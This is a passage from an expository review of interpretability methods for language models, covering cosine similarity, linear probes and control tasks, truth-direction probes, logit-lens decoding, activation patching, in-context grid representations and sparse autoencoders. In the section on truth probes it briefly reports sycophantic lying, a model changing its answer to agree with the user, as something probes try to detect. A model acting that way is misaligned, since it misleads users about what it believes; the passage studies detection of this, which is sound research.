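Wang and Sun's evidence for the split is that reversal works when the design makes the codes consistent and fails otherwise. They did not measure the similarity between an entity's vectors in the two roles. The successful designs also choose among whole entities, while the failing networks had to produce names token by token. That difference might account for part of the improvement.

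A direct test would compare the vector at the end of "Mary Stone" in a question about her with the vector from which the network predicts her name, using other people as a baseline. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of inferred and input entities is similar, but it uses two-step questions. It also shows that the result would be hard to interpret, because a network processes an input name and predicts a name at different depths, and vectors from different layers often have low similarity even for a single token.

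### Structure that appears early and then collapses

In Ye and colleagues' network, long training brought an entity's vectors together, but it can also move vectors apart. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, trained small transformers to label inputs such as "768, dark red, small circle". The number is unique to each input, and the label is one of eight combinations of two colours and four shapes. "Red circle" and "red square" are separate labels, and nothing in the training signal marks them as related.

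Early in training, the last-layer vectors nevertheless grouped by shared colour and shape, so red circles were closer to red squares than to blue squares. This grouping later faded. In the largest networks, the vectors approached an arrangement in which those with the same label coincide and those for any two different labels are equally far apart. With eight labels, the cosine similarity between vectors for different labels would then be -1/7, about -0.14. Two more complex artificial languages gave broadly similar results, although some of the early grouping remained at the end of training.

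Zhao and colleagues measured similarity differently from Ye and colleagues. They computed the dot product between every pair of inputs and correlated the results with two predicted patterns, one based on shared properties and one on labels alone. They did not compare a fixed token's vectors across contexts, but we can infer what such a comparison would show. Early in training, the vectors for inputs containing "dark red" would be relatively alike whatever the shape. In a fully collapsed network, they would form four groups, one for each shape, no closer to each other than to the blue inputs.

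Earlier in training, the network's representations of "dark red" shared a common structure, and they split into four codes as the network fitted its labels more completely. A researcher who saw only the finished network might conclude that the four codes were unrelated and that the network had never learned what they have in common. The link to generalisation is still open, since Zhao and colleagues leave it to future work.

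The choice of layer probably explains much of the contrast with Ye and colleagues. The last layer in this task only has to select a label, so it no longer needs to encode that two inputs are both red. Ye and colleagues measured a middle layer, whose vector for Austen still has to support answers about her birthplace and any other facts the network has stored about her. Zhao and colleagues found that the label-based arrangement was generally strongest near the output, while grouping by shared properties could persist in earlier layers.

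## What probes and direct decoding show that similarity does not

Ye and colleagues could read a bridge entity's name from most of its hidden vectors even while those vectors were still scattered. Cosine similarity alone would not have shown this. Researchers can look for such information with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a chosen property from hidden vectors, or with direct decoding, which uses the network's own output layer to turn a hidden vector into a token.

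### What a linear probe measures

To train a probe on "bank", a researcher labels each context as financial or riverside, collects the vectors, and divides them into a training set and a test set. A linear probe gives each vector *h* a score,

score = w · h + b

and predicts "financial" if the score is above 0. Training adjusts the weights *w* and the offset *b* until the predictions match the training labels as closely as possible.

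A linear probe's accuracy on its training set means little, because with 768 coordinates and 200 training vectors it can usually fit even random labels perfectly. High accuracy on new contexts means that some direction separates the two kinds of context. There may still be no gap between them, because a probe can also separate the two halves of one continuous cloud of vectors.

If 90% of the contexts are financial, a probe that always answers "financial" is right 90% of the time. Many researchers therefore report AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A value near 0 means the probe ranks the examples in reverse.

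A probe can pick out an informative direction even if that direction accounts for little of each vector. Similarity combines all directions into one number, which such a direction may barely affect. But a probe can only find a property that the researcher thought to label, while similarity needs only a list of which vectors belong to "bank", so it can reveal a split that nobody expected.

### Two cases in which the methods disagree

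In the earlier anisotropy example, the two vectors for "bank", (10, 1, 0) and (10, -1, 0.2), have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but a probe can distinguish them using only the sign of the second coordinate.

Subtracting the average vector also exposed that split. It would not help much in the 768-coordinate example, where a word's two senses are eight standard deviations apart on a single coordinate, but a probe with its threshold halfway between them would make only about three mistakes in 100,000. Cevoli and colleagues' classifier for "bark" succeeded in much the same way.

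The reverse can also happen. Suppose two words have these vectors:

| | Financial context | Riverside context |
|---|---|---|
| "Bank" | (1, 5, 0) | (1, 0, 5) |
| "Shop" | (-1, 5, 0) | (-1, 0, 5) |

The two vectors for "bank" have a cosine similarity of 0.04, while "bank" and "shop" in the same context have a similarity of 0.92. A clustering algorithm would therefore group the vectors by context. But a single probe with weights (1, 0, 0) distinguishes "bank" from "shop" in both contexts, and a later layer of the network could do the same.

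### Control tasks

A probe's success may come more from the probe than from the hidden vectors. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that a flexible enough classifier with enough training data can learn any task, as long as the vectors preserve the input. To test for this, they train the same kind of probe on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary is given a random label from the 45 part-of-speech tags and keeps it at every occurrence. A probe can only succeed at this task by recognising each word and memorising its label. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

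On vectors from the first layer of ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe was hardly more accurate on real tags but much better at memorising random ones. Reducing its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points.

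The control task can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points more selective on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make it easier to identify the word.

This control does not work for a single token, because every "bank" would get the same label. A researcher could instead assign a random label to each preceding word, to measure how well the probe can predict labels just by recognising that word. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts control tasks in a similar way. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden vector from a chain of reasoning will succeed, which depends partly on the vector's position in the chain. One control gives all vectors at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the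 real labels within each position. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in the other, so their predictions depended on more than position.

### Replies to the objection

A probe can score well on random labels without being too powerful. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that reads properties by prompting the model. The method reached 74.5% accuracy on random tags, about 20 points below its accuracy on real ones. This made it look like the least selective of the methods compared, although the paper's other results pointed the other way. The paper questions the assumption that hidden vectors cannot contain the answers to a random task. The random labels depend entirely on the word's identity, which hidden vectors usually contain.

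Another reply is that the real question is what the network adds to its input. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, cites Pimentel and colleagues for the point that no hidden vector can contain more information about a property than the input does. Garg therefore compares each probe with a floor, the best score possible from a few simple inputs, and a ceiling, the best score possible from the whole input:

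share recovered = (probe score - floor) / (ceiling - floor)

In one experiment, small transformers had to combine the results of several simulated studies. When the data changed, the share of variance that a probe could explain fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered 78% of the range between floor and ceiling before the change and 82% after it, so the drop in explained variance did not show that the network's representation had become worse.

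The ceiling matters for "bank" in a causal model. If half the contexts give no clue before the word, as in "The bank was steep", and the other half give a clear one, no probe can be right more than about 75% of the time, so 75% would be a perfect score. The floor could be the accuracy of a classifier that sees only the preceding word. Garg also re-examined four well-known probing studies, on geography, the board game Othello, truth and user demographics. Some of the studies' claims held up against a floor based on the text alone, but the text largely explained others.

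### DirectProbe

Zhou and Srikumar (2021) object that a probe's result depends on the classifier and how it is trained. On one task, the same classifier's accuracy varied by up to 8% between training runs. Their method, DirectProbe, uses labels but trains no classifier to predict them.

DirectProbe starts with each labelled vector as its own cluster, then repeatedly tries to merge the two closest clusters with the same label. It rejects a merger if the smallest convex region around the combined cluster would overlap with a cluster with a different label. When no more mergers are possible, the number of clusters should indicate how complicated the boundaries between labels are. If there is one cluster per label, flat boundaries can separate the labels. If there are more, some label occupies several regions with other labels in between.

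Zhou and Srikumar applied this method to 17 part-of-speech tags in five models. Four models had exactly 17 clusters, but RoBERTa-large had 1,487. A linear classifier could still fit 99.97% of the training data for RoBERTa-large, so very few hard-to-fit vectors can apparently block many mergers. The cluster count is therefore a poor estimate of the number of codes.

The distances between clusters are more informative. In BERT, the smallest distance between clusters with different labels tended to rise and fall with the accuracy of the best classifier across the layers. More than 93% of that classifier's errors on each task involved pairs of labels whose clusters were close together.

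Anand, Verma and colleagues (2024) used DirectProbe on models of computer code in *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn* and usually found about twice as many clusters as labels. They conclude that these models encode relations between tokens non-linearly, so a linear probe is not enough to study them. The RoBERTa result is a reason for caution, since a few vectors might account for the extra clusters. Among the exceptions, four of the eight models had exactly five clusters for five labels when the task was to predict the distance between a keyword and a variable or function name in the program's syntax tree.

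DirectProbe is of limited use for deciding whether one token has several codes. With 200 vectors for "bank" and 768 coordinates, a flat boundary exists for almost any division into two groups, so DirectProbe would return two clusters for random labels as well as for financial and riverside contexts. The number of clusters is informative only when there are many more vectors than coordinates.

### Training in one context and testing in another

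A single probe that reads a symbol in two contexts may be combining two separate codes. In the earlier example of symbols that rotate into new directions, the vector for p is (1, 0, 0, 0) in context A and (0, 0, 1, 0) in context B, and the vector for q is (0, 1, 0, 0) in A and (0, 0, 0, 1) in B. A probe with weights (1, -1, 1, -1) gives p a score of 1 and q a score of -1 in both contexts, but it does this by adding two detectors, one for each context. A probe trained only in context A would have weights proportional to (1, -1, 0, 0) and would give both symbols a score of 0 in context B.

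Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, turned this into a general test. They recorded neurons in monkeys that had to work out which of two sets of rules was in force. They trained a linear classifier to read the rule set from the neural activity on some types of trial, such as rewarded ones, and tested it on types it had never seen, such as unrewarded ones. An ordinary test also uses new trials, but of the same types as in training. They averaged the results over all ways of choosing the training types and called the average cross-condition generalisation performance.

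The two tests can give very different results. If each type of trial has its own random pattern of activity, a classifier trained on all of them can identify the rule set, given enough neurons, but one trained only on the rewarded types performs at chance on the others. Transfer succeeds if patterns for the same rule set cluster together, or if changing the rule set shifts every pattern in the same direction. Bernardi and colleagues found that transfer succeeded for several variables at once in all three brain areas they recorded.

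A probe trained on the financial contexts would work perfectly in the riverside ones for "bank" and "shop" in the table above. It would fail for p and q, even though a rotation perfectly aligns the two contexts. The test therefore addresses a question that Hu and colleagues' study of numbers left open, whether later layers could read a number in two tasks with the same weights. Researchers should use AUROC for this test, or re-estimate the offset in the new context, because if the new context raises every score by the same amount, the old threshold may fail although the direction still works.

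### Whether probes for truth transfer

Several recent papers apply this test to truth. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on seven sets of questions to predict whether a model's own answer was correct. Probes transferred between three sets of general-knowledge questions, but mostly failed to transfer between these and questions about biology or mathematics. In a two-dimensional plot, the hidden vectors grouped mainly by task, and the difference between right and wrong answers was much less visible.

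Azizian and colleagues also compared the weights of the probes. Most pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.5, which they loosely describe as nearly orthogonal, although 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. The vectors had 3,584 coordinates, and two random directions in such a space typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero. Similarity between probes correlated at 0.59 with how well they transferred, so it explained only about 35% of the variance in transfer.

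Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, 2026) reply that failed transfer does not rule out a shared direction, because a probe may rely on features specific to its training data instead of that direction. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes transferred well between five kinds of truth, including facts about the world, logic and fiction, but they almost entirely failed to detect sycophantic lying, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user. Yet a single probe trained on all the datasets did well on all of them.

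A joint probe can work in every context even when each context has its own code, as the weights (1, -1, 1, -1) do for p and q. Ying and colleagues take their joint probe as proof that a general truth direction exists, and they are right in the sense that one set of weights works everywhere. Azizian and colleagues found that their joint probe was only slightly worse than probes trained for each task, and about as good as adding the separate probes' weights together. They count this as evidence against a shared direction. Leaving a task out of training is a better test, and when they trained on six tasks, accuracy on the seventh fell substantially. For the same reason, transfer between Ying and colleagues' five kinds of truth is better evidence for something shared than their joint probe is.

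The cosine similarity between probes has a further problem. Suppose two probes have weights (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3), but the hidden vectors hardly vary in the last two coordinates. The probes have a similarity of only 0.1 and make nearly the same predictions. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the comparison by M, the covariance matrix of the hidden vectors in the test data:

weighted similarity(u, v) = uᵀMv / √(uᵀMu × vᵀMv)

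If the first coordinate has a variance of 1 and the others 0.01, the weighted similarity of the two probes is 0.92. In their experiments, this measure explained 98% of the variance in transfer, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) extended the result to other models, layers and subjects. The weighted measure always explained more than 93% of the variance, while ordinary cosine similarity explained as little as 6%. The weighted measure requires labelled data from the new task, so it is more useful for explaining transfer than for forecasting it. It is also meant for comparing probes. Applying the same weighting to hidden vectors would increase the influence of the high-variance coordinates, which standardisation is supposed to reduce.

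The results also depend on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" in a Llama model with 32 layers. The probes were almost perfect on these statements from layer 4, but in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC was close to 0 on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". The probes were probably detecting whether the city and the country belong together, and a negated statement is false when they do. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both affirmative and negated statements.

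Probes transferred less well to harder questions, even at later layers. A probe trained to check a count over two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on counts over five, while a probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82. Asking the model whether a statement was correct also changed the probes, and for simple facts their weights became almost orthogonal to those of probes trained on the statement alone. Given the problem with cosine similarity between probes, the drops in AUROC are more convincing evidence than this near-orthogonality.

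### Decoding bridge entities

The logit lens applies a network's output layer to an intermediate hidden vector and takes the token with the highest score. It involves no training, so it avoids the objection to probes that the classifier learned the task itself. However, it can only decode information that is already in the output layer's format.

Ye and colleagues used it on the vectors that represent a bridge entity in their network. They also copied each vector into the same position in a random question and let the remaining layers process it before reading the output. The table gives the percentage of vectors from which each method recovered the right entity. In phase 1 the network memorised its training data, in phase 2 it learned to combine ID facts in new ways, and in phase 3 it learned to use OOD facts as first steps.

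| Method | Source of the entity | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | ID facts | 92.1 | 98.8 | 99.9 |
| Logit lens | OOD facts | 67.7 | 81.3 | 99.8 |
| Remaining layers | ID facts | 97.1 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Remaining layers | OOD facts | 83.7 | 98.6 | 99.7 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that decodability does not correlate with reasoning. The ID figures support this conclusion, because the logit lens could already decode 92.1% of the entities when the network was failing nearly all new two-step questions. Such high decodability is expected, since the network had memorised the single facts, and to answer those it must produce the entity's name from the same position.

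The OOD figures are less clear. In phase 2, the gap between ID and OOD vectors was 1.3 points with the second method but 17.5 points with the logit lens, so Ye and colleagues' statement that there was no significant gap fits only the second method. The logit-lens gap almost disappeared in phase 3, as the network learned to use OOD facts as first steps, so on this measure decodability and reasoning did improve together.

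The table shows that a network can't necessarily use a vector just because the vector can be decoded. In phase 2, the remaining layers could turn 98.6% of the OOD-derived vectors for entities such as Austen into the right name, but the network could not use those vectors to find her birthplace. Naming Austen and looking up her birthplace may depend on different parts of the vector. Two vectors can both have "Austen" as their top token and still have a low cosine similarity, just as one probe could read "bank" from two very different vectors. In this case, similarity revealed a difference between ID and OOD vectors that the second decoding method almost entirely missed.

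In a separate experiment, Ye and colleagues tested whether the network needs decodable vectors to answer two-step questions. They removed all the single ID facts from training but kept the two-step questions and the single OOD facts. Early on, the network could supply some of the missing facts, which suggests that its vectors for those bridge entities were decodable. It later lost this ability while its accuracy on new two-step questions kept rising. The researchers infer that the network tends to learn codes that cannot be decoded. This tendency must depend on the training data, because the network learned to supply missing ID facts in the earlier run that left out only some of them.

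The claim that these vectors "cannot be decoded" also needs qualifying, because the experiment shows only that the network's own later layers no longer turned them into names. A linear probe trained on labelled examples might still have identified the entity, especially if each entity's vectors formed a tight cluster. Ye and colleagues did not report such a probe, so the information may have been easy to read in a different format from the one the output layer uses.

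## Whether the network uses the difference: tests by intervention

In Ye and colleagues' network, many hidden vectors could be turned into the name "Austen" well before the network could use them to find her birthplace. Similarly, when a token's vectors split into clusters, later layers may ignore whatever separates the groups. If those layers use only the first coordinate of the earlier vectors for "bank", (1, 5, 0) and (1, 0, 5), they treat the two identically despite a cosine similarity of 0.04. Whether they do so depends on their weights, which can't be determined from the vectors alone, so researchers change a vector and see what happens to the output.

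### The swap test

The basic tool is activation patching, which *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains with landmarks. The researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the vector at one layer and position, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces the vector at the same layer and position with the saved one. If the model now outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", the saved vector carries information that the model uses to recall where a landmark is.

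To test whether the network uses the difference between its vectors for "bank" in financial and riverside sentences, the researcher replaces the vector in a riverside sentence with one from a financial sentence, at the same layer, and runs the remaining layers. Even two riverside sentences give slightly different vectors, so almost any swap will change the output a little. The researcher therefore also swaps vectors between sentences in the same group and compares the effects with those of swaps between groups.

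| Swap within a group | Swap between groups | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Small change | Large change, towards outputs typical of the other group | Later layers respond to the difference between the groups |
| Small change | Small change | Later layers ignore the difference, or get the same information elsewhere |
| Large change | Equally large change | Details of the individual context matter more than the group |

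A single code for "bank" could still explain the first result, because the swap also transfers any shift that financial contexts give to every noun. To check, the researcher can add the shift measured on other nouns to a riverside vector for "bank" and see whether the network responds as it would to a financial vector for "bank". If it does, one code plus a shared shift is enough to explain the result.

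### Moving a vector between centroids

A complete swap replaces everything in the vector, including details unrelated to the split. A narrower test moves the vector only along the line between the two centroids:

h′ = h + α(c_B − c_A)

Here c_A and c_B are the centroids of the two groups, and α = 1 moves a vector from group A by the whole distance between them. One control is to move the vector equally far in a random direction. Another is to shuffle the group labels and recompute the centroids.

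Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, used this method on 144 prompts such as "Two months from March is". All the prompts end in "is", so the vectors at that position belong to one token in 144 contexts. The researchers grouped them by the month the model predicted. In Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, moving a vector from one group's centroid towards another's made the model favour the other month, mainly in the last third of the layers. These groups affect the output, but since they represent twelve predictions, it would be odd to call them twelve codes for "is".

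Haim and McNamee also changed only a vector's direction, keeping its length, which is the kind of difference cosine similarity measures. This still worked at "is" in the late layers. It failed in every layer at the starting month and the number of months, where changing both direction and length had worked in roughly the first two thirds of the layers. They conclude that angles in early layers contain information but do not control the prediction by themselves.

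The result for the number of months is puzzling. The text before "Two" is the same in every prompt, so a causal model gives "Two" the same vector each time, and the centroid for "Five" is the vector for "Five". Changing only the direction therefore produces a vector with the direction of "Five" and the length of "Two". These models rescale each vector before a layer reads it, so it is hard to see why the wrong length would remove the whole effect. Until someone explains this, the experiment is a weak reason to distrust cosine similarity in early layers.

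### Transferring a bridge entity between questions

Ordinary patching can show that a vector affects the output without showing what the vector represents. In their version, cross-query semantic patching, Ye and colleagues predict the exact answer the network should give after the swap.

Write r(e) for the entity that relation r leads to from entity e. The source question (e₁, r₁, r₂) has the bridge entity r₁(e₁) and the answer r₂(r₁(e₁)). The target question (e₅, r₆, r₇) normally has the answer r₇(r₆(e₅)). The researchers copy a vector from the source into the same layer and position of the target. If the vector represents the source's bridge entity, the network should now answer

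r₇(r₁(e₁))

which is the target's second relation applied to the source's bridge entity.

For example, suppose the source is "*Emma*, author, birthplace" and the target is "penicillin, discoverer, deathplace". The target's normal answer is London, where Alexander Fleming died. If the copied vector represents Austen, the answer should change to Winchester, where she died. A change to Steventon, her birthplace, would mean that the vector had carried over the source's final answer. A change to any other town would mean only that the swap had disrupted the network. Ye and colleagues count only Winchester as a success, whereas a test that recorded only whether the output changed would count all three as effects.

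Ye and colleagues tried many pairs of questions at every layer and position. The swap worked mainly in the middle layers at the first relation. It worked there for entities derived from ID facts and, in the last phase of training, also for those derived from OOD facts. In the first phase, it almost never worked. They take this as confirmation that usable vectors emerge only once the network generalises. But in the first phase the network could not answer new two-step questions at all, so it would probably have failed even with a perfect vector for Austen.

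They do not report swapping in an OOD-derived vector in the second phase, when the two groups were still apart, which would be the most useful case for the separate-codes view. The network's failure on questions with an OOD first step suggests that this swap would fail too, but the swap would test more directly whether the vector itself was the problem.

### Familiar words on an unfamiliar grid

Researchers disagree about whether a visible change in a word's vectors has any effect in large pretrained models. Park, Lee and colleagues (*ICLR* 2025) placed 16 unrelated words at random on a four-by-four grid and generated a long sequence by stepping from each word to a random neighbour, as in "apple bird milk sand sun". Llama-3.1-8B was given only the sequence and had to continue it with a valid neighbour.

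The researchers averaged each word's recent vectors at layer 26 of 32 and plotted the averages along their first two principal components. After enough text, the 16 points formed the grid. In a version with a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6 but almost opposite each other by layer 26, matching their places on the ring. When the ring used the days of the week in scrambled order, the usual weekly circle stayed in the first two components and the new ring appeared in the next two.

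To track the change, Park and colleagues used a measure called Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ A_ij |h_i − h_j|²

A_ij is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise, so the energy is low when neighbours have similar vectors. The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. The researchers concluded that the reorganisation allows the model to do the task.

Park and colleagues also tested by intervention whether the network uses the difference. They changed only the first two principal components of the vector of the last word in the sequence to match another word's average. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word in 57% of cases on the grid, and in 68% when they changed three components. The figure was 17% without any change and 16% with a random vector. They describe the experiment as preliminary and say that the components have some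 causal role.

### A simpler explanation

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) reproduced the grid in the same model. Accuracy, the total probability that the model gives to valid neighbours, reached about 0.90 after roughly 1,000 tokens.

If "bird" came after "apple" earlier in the sequence, an induction circuit predicts "bird" when "apple" appears again. The circuit needs two kinds of attention head, the units that carry out attention within a layer. Previous-token heads copy information about each token into the position after it. Induction heads then attend to positions that follow earlier occurrences of the current token. Consecutive words in the sequence are always neighbours on the grid, so predicting a word that followed the current one earlier always gives a valid answer, without any map of the grid.

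Arditi tested this by setting the output of selected heads to zero.

| Heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 |

Without the top 32 induction heads, the vectors still formed a grid but accuracy more than halved, so the grid is not enough for good performance. Removing the previous-token heads disrupted both the grid and performance on the task. This doesn't show whether the task depends on the grid, because the induction heads also use the output of the previous-token heads.

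Arditi attributes the grid to previous-token heads mixing each word's vector with that of a neighbour. In a toy version, each word starts with a random vector and adds the average of its neighbours' vectors. One such step was enough to produce a clear grid in the plot. If the 16 starting vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, two adjacent words in the middle of the grid, with four neighbours each, end up with a cosine similarity of 0.4. Two diagonal ones have 0.1, and words more than two steps apart have 0.

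The same mixing splits the vectors for a single word into clusters. In Arditi's plot of individual occurrences, the vectors for "math" after "plane" formed a different cluster from those for "math" after "egg", and each cluster lay towards the preceding word. Clustering the vectors for "math" might therefore give one group for each preceding word, even though "math" has the same place on the grid in all of them.

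Arditi acknowledges that real attention heads transform the vectors they copy, unlike those in the toy version. The theory also doesn't explain why the grid becomes visible only late in the sequence, even though previous-token heads are active from the start.

### Whether the grid affects the output

Ransome, in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, argues that the geometry is more than a by-product. Removing three directions that contained most of the grid reduced accuracy from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing three random directions left it at 89.7%. Removing the top 32 previous-token heads left accuracy at 28%, and removing the grid directions as well reduced it to 20%, close to the chance level of 18.8%. The grid directions seem to matter even without those heads.

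However, the random directions are a weak control. Three random directions out of 4,096 contain on average less than 0.1% of a vector's squared length, while the 16 words differ most along the grid directions. Removing the grid directions therefore makes the words harder to tell apart, which would harm copying even if the arrangement of the words were irrelevant. Park and colleagues' intervention has the same weakness, since giving "apple" some of the components of "sand" may simply make the model treat it as "sand". A better test would subtract the preceding word's contribution from the last vector in the sequence. If Arditi is right, this would remove the grid pattern but leave the current word recognisable, and accuracy should hardly change.

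Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, ran something close to the swap test. They paired a sequence from a grid with one from a ring, both ending in the same word, and copied the last word's vector from the grid sequence into the ring sequence. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model's preference for grid neighbours is fully restored, the swap scored 0.60 at layer 16, 0.86 at layer 26 and 0.99 at layer 30. The score at layer 16 is more informative than the one at layer 30, where a score near 1 is almost guaranteed because little computation remains between the vector and the prediction.

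Moving the vector along the line between the grid and ring centroids had much less effect than the complete swap. Averaged over layers 20 to 28, adding the difference between the centroids once scored 0.09. Adding it five times scored 0.45, compared with 0.02 for a random direction and -0.01 for shuffled labels. The direction affects the output, but most of what the complete swap transfers is not along it. One reason may be that the researchers used a single direction for all words, although each word has its own neighbours.

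Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that the model both copies and infers the structure. As evidence against copying alone, they report that late-layer swaps also shifted predictions toward grid neighbours that had never appeared next to the word in the ring sequence. But the inserted vector came from a grid sequence of 1,400 tokens, where the model had probably seen those pairs many times, so the vector could have carried over predictions the model had made by copying.

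Even if the grid helps with this task, the model may not be able to use it for anything else. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) call a representation inert in a context if it plays no causal role in the response. They tested four Gemma and OLMo models. When the sequence was part of the model's own reply, the models reliably continued it with valid neighbours. When it was in the user's message, with a few formatting tokens between it and the answer, they struggled, although the geometry was equally good. We would expect this if the models were copying, since the current word is no longer the last token. The models also did poorly when they had to learn a rule such as "move two steps down" from examples, reaching at most about 40% accuracy on the four-by-four grid. Some exceeded 75% when the prompt stated each word's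 coordinates.

### Unnatural vectors and backup pathways

Interventions can put a network into states it would never reach by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves this for a simple case, in which a group's vectors fill a circle and the researcher replaces one coordinate at a time. If the circle has a radius of 1, the points (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9) both lie inside it. Replacing the second coordinate of the first point with that of the second point gives (0.9, 0.9), which lies outside the circle.

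A complete swap puts a vector that the network produced in one context into another where it would not normally occur, such as the vector for a financial "bank" into a sentence about a river. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites a finding that patching results contain interaction effects that grow with the distance between the original vector and its replacement. Vectors from different groups are further apart, so a swap between groups may disturb the output more even if the network does not use the split. A change towards the outputs typical of the other group is therefore better evidence that the network uses the split than a large change alone.

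The software library *reward-lens* (2026) checks for unnatural vectors by measuring their distance from the average of natural ones, adjusted for how much the coordinates vary and correlate. By default, it flags distances above 2. Unless the distance were also adjusted for the number of coordinates, this limit would be far too strict for a full hidden vector, because a typical vector from a normal distribution with 768 coordinates is about 28 units from the average on this measure. It is safer to set the limit from the distances of natural vectors that were not used to compute the average.

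Interventions can also miss a difference that the network normally uses. Makelov and colleagues cite evidence that some parts of a language model become active only when a researcher disables another part, and then perform its function. In the "bank" example, attention can carry the clue directly from "river" to later tokens. If a swap has no effect, the researcher can repeat it at several layers, or replace the vectors at the clue words as well.

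### Misleading subspaces

Makelov and colleagues' main warning is that a swap along a single direction can change the output in exactly the expected way even if the network does not normally use that direction.

One example is a network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden units with values (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so only the third carries the input to the output.

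The hidden vector for an input of 1 is (1, 0, 1). Replacing its component along the direction (1, 1, 0) with the one from an input of 5 gives (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2×2 + 1 = 5. Variation in the first unit has activated the second, which is normally dormant. This makes the direction appear to carry the input, although the swap leaves the third unit unchanged.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, using unfinished sentences with two names. In one, Mary and John go to a shop, and John gives some milk to someone, who should be named next as "Mary". The researchers looked for a direction that carries the order of the names, choosing it by how strongly a swap along it changed the model's preference between the names. In the hidden units of one layer's feed-forward network, the best direction reduced the preference for the right name by 46.7%, while swapping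 all the units increased it by 8%. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. For a direction in the model's main hidden vector, the reduction was 140.7% before this removal and 127.5% after it, which means that the preference reversed on average in both cases.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and say these are real facts about how a network distributes information over its units. They also argue that the removal test is unreliable, because it rejects even the third unit in the toy network. If you remove the part of that unit's direction that cannot affect the output and swap along what is left, the output is 1.8 instead of 5.

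This figure depends on leaving the shortened direction at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as the definition of a swap along a direction requires, makes the output 5 again. But the misleading direction then also gives 5, so the test still does not distinguish the two. The toy network has only one output, and a swap along the one direction that affects it always transfers the whole answer. The test is more informative in a real layer because it has hundreds of outputs. Makelov and colleagues say that the distinction between the directions is artificial in the toy network.

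Wu and colleagues also question the GPT-2 result. The swap in the feed-forward units changed the model's chosen name only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several parts of a model often contribute to one choice, so a part can matter even if changing it alone doesn't reverse the choice. Still, the contrast between 46.7% for one direction and -8% for all the units is good reason to doubt that the model normally relies on that direction.

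The warning applies most strongly to directions that researchers find by searching for a large effect on the output. The line between two centroids is safer because the groups, by definition, do not differ along a dormant direction. Such a direction therefore contributes nothing to the difference between their centroids.

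## Sparse autoencoders and the same token in different contexts

An intervention can show that later layers respond differently to two groups of vectors for "bank", but not how the groups differ. A sparse autoencoder can suggest an answer. It rewrites each hidden vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set (the dictionary), and researchers interpret each feature by looking at the text where it is active. If the financial and riverside vectors share a feature for "bank" and differ only in features for the surrounding text, the network seems to have one code for the word, combined with information about context. If they share no feature for the word, the network seems to have two codes. However, the result depends partly on how the researcher trained the autoencoder.

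### Training a sparse autoencoder

The encoder computes how active each feature is in a hidden vector h, and the decoder adds the active features back together:

f = ReLU(Wₑ(h − b_d) + bₑ)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, which allows most features to be inactive. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b to minimise

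loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

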